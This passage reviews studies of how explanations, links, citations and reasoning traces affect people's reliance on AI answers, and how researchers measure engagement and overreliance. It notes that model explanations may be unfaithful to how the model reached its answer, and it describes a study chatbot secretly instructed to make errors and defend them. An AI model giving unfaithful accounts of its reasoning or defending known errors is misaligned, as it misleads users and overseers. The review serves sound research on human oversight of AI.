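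A language model's explanation or reasoning trace need not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates an explanation's faithfulness (whether it matches what the model did) from its plausibility (whether it makes sense to readers) and its utility (whether it helps them do something). A language model can write plausible reasons for a false answer as well as for a true one. Users may not see the trace itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead.

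It therefore matters which outcome a study measured. A study may measure whether readers like an explanation, by asking them to rate its usefulness or their trust in the AI. It may measure whether they use the explanation, for example by opening a link or changing their answer. Or it may measure whether the explanation helps them catch errors, which requires researchers to include some wrong answers and know which ones they are.

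### Explanations and links

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. In 13 cases ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, and in nine of them the participant ended up agreeing with it. From what participants said, three features of the replies seemed to affect their reliance: supporting details (which Kim and colleagues call the explanation), contradictions, and sources.

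The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two options. For each question, participants saw one reply from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and taken the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. Each participant saw right and wrong answers in four forms (alone, with an explanation, with three links, and with both) and got no feedback.

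| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Rating of the justification for wrong answers (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

Averaged over replies with and without links, explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 7. Links raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8. Explanations mostly made people agree more, whether the answer was right or wrong, while links made them somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

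Participants' ratings did not help identify the errors. When replies had an explanation but no links, participants rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. They also became much less likely to want to ask anything further.

Participants who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong without help. More than half of participants would probably have answered wrongly without Theta, so the 78% figure greatly overstates how many errors Theta caused. The differences between columns are more informative.

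As with cognitive forcing, whether explanations or links give higher average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Participants in this study answered 48% of questions correctly with explanations alone and 53% with links alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been higher with explanations (72%) than with links (69%).

### Explanations that contradict themselves

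Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at roughly half.

Participants agreed with 83% of wrong answers that had consistent explanations, 70% of those whose explanations contained a contradiction, and 73% of those with no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanations without making people warier than they were of answers with no explanation.

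Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text and did not plant them, so the comparison is between three questions and nine different ones. People may have had other reasons to doubt those three answers. But agreement was still strikingly high, at 70%. The statements that refuted each answer were in a single paragraph of fewer than 180 words, and the researchers expected most people to be able to notice them. Participants may have stopped reading too soon or read the whole paragraph without comparing its parts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

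### Who opened the links

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, and 45 clicked on at least one for each of the four questions that had them. Overall, participants clicked on a link about a quarter of the time.

| Participant's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links in the reply | 73% | 20% |
| Links, none opened | 75% | 24% |
| Links, at least one opened | 82% | 37% |

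Participants did better on questions where they opened a link, and spent about twice as long on them (2.1 minutes against 1.1). They chose when to click, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of person who clicks. Still, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources, so the links did help some people.

Even after opening a link, participants gave the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time. The linked pages were real and relevant, and mostly accurate as far as the researchers could tell. In the checking-rate model's terms, people seldom checked, and their checks often failed to correct the error. Making links more prominent would address only the low rate of checking.

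Links may also affect people who don't open them. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources, which suggests they treated the presence of links as a sign of quality. If so, a link might raise trust even if the linked page isn't useful.

### Citations that support nothing

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations taken from the top results of a web search based on the answer. Others saw random citations from earlier participants' questions, which had nothing to do with the answer.

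Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, and that five citations had no more effect than one. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over a number to reveal a web address, so these cases don't show that anybody read a source. When people did check a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citation (7.55 against 7.73). This is consistent with irrelevant citations reassuring only people who don't check them.

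Participants also gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people check, but the study can't show that checking was the cause, because participants chose what to check and may well have checked the answers they already doubted. That would fit the theory behind the study, which holds that trusting someone means being willing not to monitor them. Researchers could test how checking affects trust by randomly assigning some participants to open the source.

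The study also measured only trust. The researchers did not check whether the chatbot's answers were correct, so it is unknown whether citations made participants believe more false answers.

### Evidence in the same window

People open sources far more often in some studies than in others. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, half of them wrong. Each claim came with two evidence documents, which participants could open with a click without leaving the page. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

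The AI displayed its verdict and how certain it was. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. In the third group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 57% and 55% in the groups with explanations. Some people evidently used the explanation in place of the evidence.

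This did not clearly affect their decisions. Participants used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither figure varied significantly with the kind of explanation. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence, but every group could see it, so the experiment can't show what it contributed. People with explanations of the verdict used 39% of wrong verdicts, against 36% for those without explanations. This increase is not much smaller than the 7 points that Kim and colleagues found, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

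The effort of checking probably explains part of the difference in how often people opened sources, since a box on the same page is easier to open than a link to another website. The task probably matters too. Warren and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were going to publish the assessments, which gave them a good reason to read the evidence. In early trials, people concentrated on the evidence so much that they neglected the AI. The researchers then stopped asking whether the claim was true and instead asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They also set a limit of five minutes per claim. These conditions are very different from glancing at an AI summary above search results.

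The option to do more research also makes the 36% hard to compare with other measures of overreliance. An unsure participant could choose it without saying the AI was wrong, whereas participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to commit to an answer.

People who trusted the AI more said they relied less on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29) and more on the explanations (0.26). This resembles what Ding and colleagues found and, as in their study, the correlations don't show what causes what. The paper's correlation between trust and use of the AI's verdicts is harder to interpret, because it is positive for all participants together (0.43) but negative within each of the three groups. Since the groups did not differ in how much they trusted the AI, at least one of these results is probably a mistake.

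### Asking the AI to explain itself

People can ask a chatbot about whatever they don't understand, which might encourage them to think more about a decision than a fixed explanation would. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, and could change their decisions after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

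One group got no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds, such as a chart of which facts about the applicant had mattered most and a tool for seeing how the prediction would change if those facts were different. A third group got the same explanations through a chat with buttons and menus. A fourth could type questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which selected explanations and put them into words. (A fifth group had a version of the button chat that directed people back to the reasons for their first decision. It did not significantly improve trust or reliance.)

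| | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time in the study (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

People who saw explanations of any kind were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. The benefits and harms roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People using the GPT-4 chat were the worst at keeping a right answer, and significantly worse than people with the dashboard. They were also the worst of the groups with explanations at identifying which facts had most influenced the AI's answer.

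People who used the dashboard or the button chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. According to the abstract, conversation can also improve understanding and trust compared with a dashboard, but these gains were slight and not statistically significant.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something in more detail than they do. They didn't measure the illusion directly, but the results are probably not due to people ignoring the explanations. The chats required people to view at least two kinds of explanation for each applicant, and people with the GPT-4 chat spent nearly three times as long in the study as people without explanations, although they probably spent some of that time typing and waiting. Evidently, people can spend a lot of time with an explanation and still defer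 to the AI when they shouldn't.

There are two reasons for caution about the 11%. The AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person had few chances to keep a right answer against its advice. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the rest of the study.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation might reassure people just by being there. Researchers can test this with a placebic explanation, which looks like a real one but contains no relevant information. Ding and colleagues' random citations were placebic explanations.

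Lukassen and colleagues ran tests with electricity forecasts, using language models instead of people as judges, and included a written placebo in one of the tests. The explanations came from a method that a language model had previously scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

In the placebo experiment, the judges estimated how far off a forecast was. They always had the data behind the forecast, and sometimes also had either an explanation of it or a placebo, which was an explanation of a forecast for a different week. They were right 45% of the time without an explanation, 48% with the real one and 46% with the placebo, differences that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively.

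Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, regardless of its content. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The increase with real explanations was statistically significant but small, and the increase with the placebo narrowly missed significance. In another of their experiments, adding an explanation to the same data did not significantly raise confidence. The placebo also contained some information, since it described the same household and forecasting model, and some of it may have been true of every week.

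In the task where explanations seemed to make the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts, the researchers had deliberately distorted the data. The judges flagged 30% of the distorted forecasts without an explanation and only 15% with one. The explanations accurately described how the forecasting model had used the distorted data, but did not show that the data were unusual for the time of year. An explanation can therefore describe a model accurately and still hide the model's errors.

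We don't yet know whether people would react in the same way. Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Shymanski and colleagues in which people found placebic explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. That finding concerns satisfaction, and testing whether people catch fewer errors would require repeating the electricity experiment with human participants.

### Reasoning traces that people dislike and models learn from

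The length of a reasoning trace makes it harder to check, although the intermediate steps it includes should in theory make it easier to check than a short explanation. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a trace. Several complained that such traces were too long, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions, for example where the model had gone back and corrected itself. Some said they checked claims by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew.

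Traces are hard to read partly because developers mostly use them to improve model performance. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared how traces affect performance with how people rate them. They trained four small language models to answer questions about the timing of events, using different kinds of trace as training examples, and asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate five traces.

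Training on original reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, produced the most accurate model in three of four cases. But people found these traces the most mentally demanding and gave them the lowest ratings, about 3.4 out of 5, for qualities such as how easy they were to follow. People gave the highest ratings to short traces that a simple program had assembled from the relevant facts, and these were among the least useful for training.

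A trace that helps a model may therefore be unpleasant for a person to read. The study doesn't show whether such a trace also makes errors harder to catch, because participants only gave ratings.

### Can readers of a trace tell right from wrong?

Palod and colleagues did test this, with physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their 125 participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems, so they had to depend on what the AI showed them. Each participant judged whether eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were wrong, were correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Participants saw the answer alone, or with the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

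| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 60% | 75% | 66% | 74% | 68% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 54% | 54% | 51% | 58% | 47% |
| Judged correctly overall | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 60% |
| Found the explanation helpful | n/a | 57% | 64% | 83% | 72% |

In the table, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong ones at the same rate. They did better because they recognised more right answers, not because they caught more errors. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. These results don't support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct.

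Palod and colleagues recommend giving arguments for and against, because only the group that saw them accepted more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones. The idea is sensible, but each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments by 25 people, so a difference of less than about 14 points, such as the fall from 54% to 47%, could well be due to chance.

People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide to how well the explanations helped them judge answers. They most often found the one-sided argument helpful, although it led them to accept the most wrong answers. They least often found the full trace helpful, although it tied for the best overall judgments. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. A convincing trace may have persuaded them to accept the answer, or they may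 have called a trace helpful because it agreed with what they already thought.

### Making a trace easier to check

A better layout might make long traces easier to follow. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a language model divide its solutions to mathematical word problems into self-contained steps, each with its goal, assumptions and result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. In an experiment with 80 people, one group checked solutions in this form and the other ordinary step-by-step solutions. Each person saw two right solutions and two wrong ones. If they thought a solution was wrong, they wrote a correction and the model tried again.

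| | Structured steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Participants who recognised at least one error | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People rated the structured version as significantly more useful and easier to use, but their judgments were slightly less accurate with it, though not significantly so. More concerning, only 35% of people with structured steps recognised an error, compared with 56% of people with ordinary steps, even though the design was intended to help people check. These figures, in the last row, come from the number of people the paper includes in its analysis of corrections. By a rough calculation, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it isn't conclusive.

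Length may be part of the reason. The structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, counting hidden formatting codes, because each step repeats the information needed to check it. A neat layout may also have made the structured solutions look more trustworthy, although trust ratings were nearly the same in both groups.

It would help to ask readers where the error is, because a reader who points to the faulty step has almost certainly read it, while guessing whether an answer is right or wrong succeeds half the time. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an experiment that presents the same problems in different formats, mixes sound traces with traces containing planted errors, and tests whether readers can locate the errors. It measures how useful readers think a format is separately from how well they check it, so popularity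 alone can't make a format look effective.

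## Ways of measuring engagement: time, gaze, learning and reliance

Few evaluations ask people to find an error. Researchers usually infer engagement from something easier to record, such as how long people spend on a screen, what they click or whether they change their answer. These measures partly reflect thinking, but they also vary for other reasons, so a person who checked the AI's output and a person who didn't can produce the same figures.

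### Time

The easiest measure to collect is how long people spend with the AI's output on the screen, on the assumption that more time means more thought. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found, contrary to their expectations, that participants didn't read every explanation. The 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they read a table of facts, gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown in a bar chart, a paragraph of text or highlighting in the table.

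In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion. They spent about half as long on it when it matched their first answer as when it didn't, so surprising suggestions seem to have attracted more attention. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that went against the data, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. That figure probably overstates how little people read, because this was the easiest of the 15 cases and the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer.

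People who gave their final answer within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for people who took more than 20 seconds. This is probably because people spend longer on hard cases and get more of them wrong, rather than because thinking longer made their answers worse.

People also took four times as long with the text explanation as with the suggestion alone, partly because a paragraph takes time to read. Among those who saw the text and had no prior experience with AI, 77% switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and 73% switched when they were right and it was wrong. These are small subgroups, but the extra time seems to have made people easier to persuade without helping them judge the advice. Time is most informative when everyone sees the same material, as in the comparison between suggestions that agreed and disagreed with their first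 answer.

### Fifty tasks in a row

People also speed up during a study. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that long experiments might themselves cause overreliance, since many ask participants to make 20 to 50 similar decisions. They had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Each set of five contained one wrong suggestion, so the researchers could track overreliance across the series.

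According to the researchers' fitted lines, people in the single session went from about 24 seconds per biography to about 10, while their overreliance rose from about 47% to 60%. Practice could explain the faster answers but not the rise in overreliance. A study with five tasks and a study with 50 might therefore report different rates of overreliance for the same people using the same AI.

Splitting the work into short sessions didn't clearly help. People in the short sessions took about twice as long per biography but, by one analysis, accepted more of the wrong suggestions. The researchers suspect that the extra time came from reading on phones, since they had sent the links by WhatsApp. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the design may not have made the work less tedious. Each condition had only about a dozen people, and overall rates of overreliance did not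 differ significantly between conditions. The study therefore leaves open whether overreliance rose because people got bored or because they came to trust the AI.

### Gaze and clicks

Eye tracking is more specific than timing because it can show which part of a screen someone looked at. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a study of AI advice about shift plans, with and without explanations. The explanations drew people's gaze towards the AI's advice and away from the plan, but did not reliably change how long they looked at either.

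A researcher who counted gaze on the explanation as engagement would call this result a success. The study suggests that the explanations reduced the need to verify the plan by eye. But people may also have been checking less, since catching a mistake in the plan requires looking at the plan. To interpret gaze, a researcher needs to know where on the screen people would have to look to catch a mistake, and should ideally decide this before collecting data.

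Clicks show that someone opened something, but not that they read it. Many of Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link and still gave the AI's wrong answer. Click logs can also miss real checks, such as when someone compares an answer with what they already know or looks it up on their phone.

### Logs of a conversation

A conversation with a chatbot may run to many turns before the user produces anything, so there is often no single decision to time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, instead recorded 77 people's mouse and keyboard activity as they used a chatbot for three tasks: ranking items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had secret instructions to make particular errors and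 to defend them if challenged.

The researchers cut the logs into overlapping windows of between 10 and 60 seconds and used software to group similar windows. They then looked for groups whose members had overrelied a lot or a little:

- In trip planning, people who overrelied more pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who overrelied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
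- In the summary and the trip plan, people who overrelied less often began by scrolling through the task page.
- In the ranking task, people who overrelied more went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer and then did the ranking on their own.
- In the summary, people who overrelied more moved large blocks of text, and people who overrelied less made small edits at particular places.

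The remaining pattern best illustrates the limits of logs. In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat. They had noticed that something was odd and asked follow-up questions, such as how a suggestion could work without air on the moon. Yet they tended to accept the chatbot's answer, and one participant reported that it had convinced them. These people were probably engaged, but they checked the chatbot's claims by asking the chatbot. Counting pauses and follow-up questions in a log would correctly identify them as engaged but would be a poor measure of how many errors they caught.

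The patterns are correlations, and some come from very few people. Each window was assigned the participant's score for the whole task, so a pattern may identify a type of participant rather than the moment when they missed an error. Someone short of time might paste a lot whether or not they trusted the chatbot. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. They still had a good reason to use logs, because when they tried thinking aloud in pilot tests, people stopped talking if unsupervised and found the work more demanding if supervised.

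### Agreement with planted errors

The researchers judged who had overrelied in the summary and the trip plan by counting the planted errors left in the finished work. One strength of this measure is that the researchers know exactly what is wrong. People can check for an error and still miss it, although the usual assumption is that a surviving error went unchecked.

An error can also be missing from a participant's final work even though the participant never noticed it. The article task had 11 planted errors, such as a changed detail about why people sneeze. Someone who pasted half of the chatbot's summary without reading it would leave out the errors in the other half and appear more careful than someone who pasted all of it. Similarly, a traveller with no interest in museums will leave out a false museum price. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only errors on topics the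 participant kept, or by asking participants afterwards to mark what was wrong.

### Self-reported effort

Researchers often ask people how hard they worked, commonly with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with separate ratings for things such as mental demand, effort and time pressure. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used it with 47 people who read a short story by O. Henry and wrote two pieces about it, one analytical and one creative. Each person had an AI suggestion for one piece and no help with the other. The suggestion was a complete answer if the piece was analytical and a set of bullet points if it was creative.

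Only one of the 14 workload comparisons was statistically significant. People reported more effort on the creative piece when they had the bullet points (5.7 against 4.9). With so many comparisons, this result could easily be chance. Completion times didn't differ significantly either. By these measures the suggestions made almost no difference, although 37 of the 47 participants said they had used them. Perhaps the effort people saved on composing went into reading and adapting the suggestions, leaving the total about the same.

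People's reports of their own reliance are an uncertain guide too, as the conflicting correlations in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues suggest.

### Similarity to the AI's text

Welzel and Vincent measured how closely each piece of writing resembled the AI's suggestion, because writing has no simple equivalent of accepting or rejecting advice. Their simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If each text has 100 distinct words and they share 20, the similarity is 20/180, or 0.11. They used three other measures to compare grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment.

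The study's most valuable feature is its baseline. The researchers also compared the suggestion with pieces by people who had never seen it:

| | Never saw the suggestion | Saw the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 |

Similarity in meaning to the suggestion was 0.676 for people who had seen it and 0.642 for people who hadn't, a difference that was not significant. The baseline was high presumably because everyone was writing about the same story, so a score of 0.676 is not by itself a sign of heavy copying. The other three differences were significant, though the one for shared words barely was. The increases came mainly from the analytical piece, where people had a complete answer to draw on.

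Welzel and Vincent measured what they call adoption, which they distinguish from overreliance. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so using them was not necessarily a mistake. Adoption doesn't rule out engagement, because a person may keep a sentence after thinking hard about it. Low similarity to the suggestion doesn't show independence either, because someone can borrow a whole argument while rewriting every sentence. More participants said they had taken direction from the suggestion than said they had taken wording.

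Showing people the measure can change what they do. In a follow-up, four students wrote with similarity scores updating beside their text. One tried to lower the scores, while another decided they could use the AI more.

### Changes of mind after advice

When answers are clearly right or wrong, researchers can record each person's answer before and after they see the AI's advice. This avoids counting coincidental agreement as reliance, for instance when someone already had the same wrong answer as the AI.

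Two measures separate good changes of mind from bad ones. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right:

RAIR = switches to the right answer ÷ all such cases

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong:

RSR = right answers kept ÷ all such cases

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports counts that show how these measures work. Its 108 participants each answered 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion.

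| First answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,131 | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 281 |
| Right | Wrong | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 264 |

RAIR is 200/(200 + 281), or 42%, and RSR is 109/(109 + 94), or 54%. People therefore switched in 42% of the cases where switching would have helped and 46% of the cases where it would have hurt. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign here that they could tell good advice from bad. Spillner's participants did somewhat better, switching 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong.

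The counts also show how much coincidence can matter. When the AI was wrong, people ended with a wrong answer in 358 of 486 cases (74%). In 264 of those cases the person had been wrong before seeing any advice, and in only 94 did someone give up a right answer. A study that recorded only final answers might report the full 74% as overreliance. The AI may still have done some harm in the 264 cases where people were already wrong, by making them more confident or discouraging them from thinking again.

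People sometimes change their answers for reasons other than the AI's advice. In 62 cases, someone had the right answer, saw the AI give the right answer too, and then switched to a wrong one, which the AI can hardly have persuaded them to do. This happened in about 5% of the cases where both were right, so perhaps ten of the 94 harmful switches were also slips or second thoughts unrelated to the advice.

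A change of mind is even weaker evidence of engagement. Chen and colleagues inferred engagement partly from changed answers, and reported that several kinds of explanation increased engagement. But a participant who copies every AI suggestion will change their answer whenever the AI disagrees, and so will look highly engaged.

### Why accuracy hides the difference

Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed reported the accuracy of final decisions, while ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Accuracy alone can't distinguish checking the AI's answers from accepting them all. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and two people each start with 75 right answers, 60 where the AI is right and 15 where it is wrong. The first person accepts every AI answer and finishes with 80 right. The second also finishes with 80, by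 keeping the 60, switching to the AI's answer on ten of the 20 questions that only the AI had right, and keeping ten of the 15 right answers that the AI contradicts. RAIR is the share of those 20 questions on which a person switches, and RSR is the share of those 15 answers that a person keeps. The first person therefore has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and the second has 50% and 67%.

Researchers need to report both measures, because a design can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features influenced the AI, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the first difference could be anything from 0.3 to 33 percentage points), but they suggest that examples made people more willing to follow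 the AI in general.

A combined score can hide the same thing. In two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them. The paper warns against treating the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

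RAIR and RSR require participants to give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review asked for one. Asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so it may change the behaviour being measured. It also differs from how people often use an AI at work, where they see its suggestion before they have formed a view. Researchers could estimate the effect by asking only some participants for a first answer and comparing the two groups' final answers.

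(The formula for RSR in the review's appendix has a misprint. The same expression stands above and below the line, which would always give 1.)

### What people learn

Another approach is to take the AI away and test what people have learned. Gajos and Mamykina chose this measure because learning from an explanation requires some thought about it, while following a recommendation does not. Their participants saw pairs of meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered three questions for each of eight facts: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. The researchers mixed the 24 questions together.

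Every participant experienced three conditions, two of them without AI. With minimal feedback, participants learned only whether their answer was right. With explanation feedback, they also saw a one-line explanation after answering. The third condition varied between experiments and used a simulated AI that was always right.

The researchers scored improvement as normalised change, which compares a gain with the room there was to improve. If *b* is the share of questions a person got right before help and *f* is the share they got right later, then

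- *c* = (*f* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) if they improved
- *c* = (*f* − *b*)/*b* if they got worse
- *c* = 0 if nothing changed

For example, someone who knew one of three facts before and two of three afterwards has gained 1/3 out of a possible 2/3, so *c* is 0.5. Someone who went from two facts to one would score −0.5.

A positive average doesn't prove learning. The formula divides gains by the room left to improve, so lucky gains count for a lot among people who start well. By a simple calculation, someone who learns nothing and has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would average about 0.08 over two facts. The comparison with minimal feedback therefore matters more than the score.

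| | Improvement while help was present | Learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (251 people)** | | |
| Minimal feedback | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| Explanation feedback | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 |
| **Experiment 2 (268 people)** | | |
| Minimal feedback | 0.110 | 0.157 |
| Explanation feedback | 0.178 | 0.354 |
| Own answer first, then AI recommendation with explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 |
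| **Experiment 3 (221 people)** | | |
| Minimal feedback | 0.158 | 0.138 |
| Explanation feedback | 0.144 | 0.320 |
| AI explanation without a recommendation | 0.422 | 0.342 |

In the first experiment, a recommendation with an explanation helped people choose better at the time, but they learned no more than people who had only been told whether they were right. The explanations did contain useful information, because people learned from them when they were shown as feedback. In the second experiment, answering first also improved people's decisions, but they didn't learn from it.

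In the third, the AI gave only the explanation. It told participants, for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat, and they had to look at the two meals and work out the answer. They made better decisions and learned roughly as much as they did from explanation feedback. The idea came partly from navigation research, in which people who saw their position on a map without turn-by-turn arrows found their way equally well and learned more about the area.

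A replication of the third experiment supported all its conclusions. (The paper gives the replication's size as 300 in one place and 270 in another.) Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid, which might by itself have made the two groups learn differently. The replication helps with this problem because everyone in it was a volunteer, and they learned from the explanations too.

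The design also used green arrows, which pointed to the recommended answer when the AI made a recommendation and to the explanation when it gave only an explanation. Some of the learning may therefore have come from the arrows drawing attention to the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina think this effect was very small, because people learned from explanation feedback without any such emphasis. That is reasonable, though people may read feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional advice. Putting the arrows in the same place in both conditions would show whether they mattered.

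Learning can understate or overstate engagement. A nutritionist could examine every explanation closely and learn nothing, because they already knew the facts. People can also learn without reading explanations. In the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people who saw correct labels with no explanations still seemed to get better at recognising building styles. A test given a few minutes later also measures only short-term retention.

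As with cognitive forcing, people high in need for cognition seemed to benefit more. Across the third experiment and its replication, they scored 0.388 for learning from the explanation alone, compared with 0.255 for people low in need for cognition. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned from either kind of feedback.

### Less overreliance, but no learning

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, asking people for their own answer first was one of the designs that reduced overreliance, but here it produced no learning. These results appear to conflict if overreliance and learning both measure engagement.

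Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who answer before seeing the AI's recommendation may think harder about what they already know and become more willing to stick to it. That would help them resist a wrong recommendation even if they barely read the explanation. Learning instead requires taking in new information and connecting it with the decision. On this account, overreliance and learning measure different kinds of thought, and a design can encourage one kind without the other.

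The evidence for this is indirect. The two experiments used different tasks, and the AI was wrong a quarter of the time in one and never in the other. The overreliance study also combined results from three forcing designs, only one of which had people give their own answer first. A better test would measure overreliance and learning in the same people, by including some wrong recommendations and then testing everyone without the AI.

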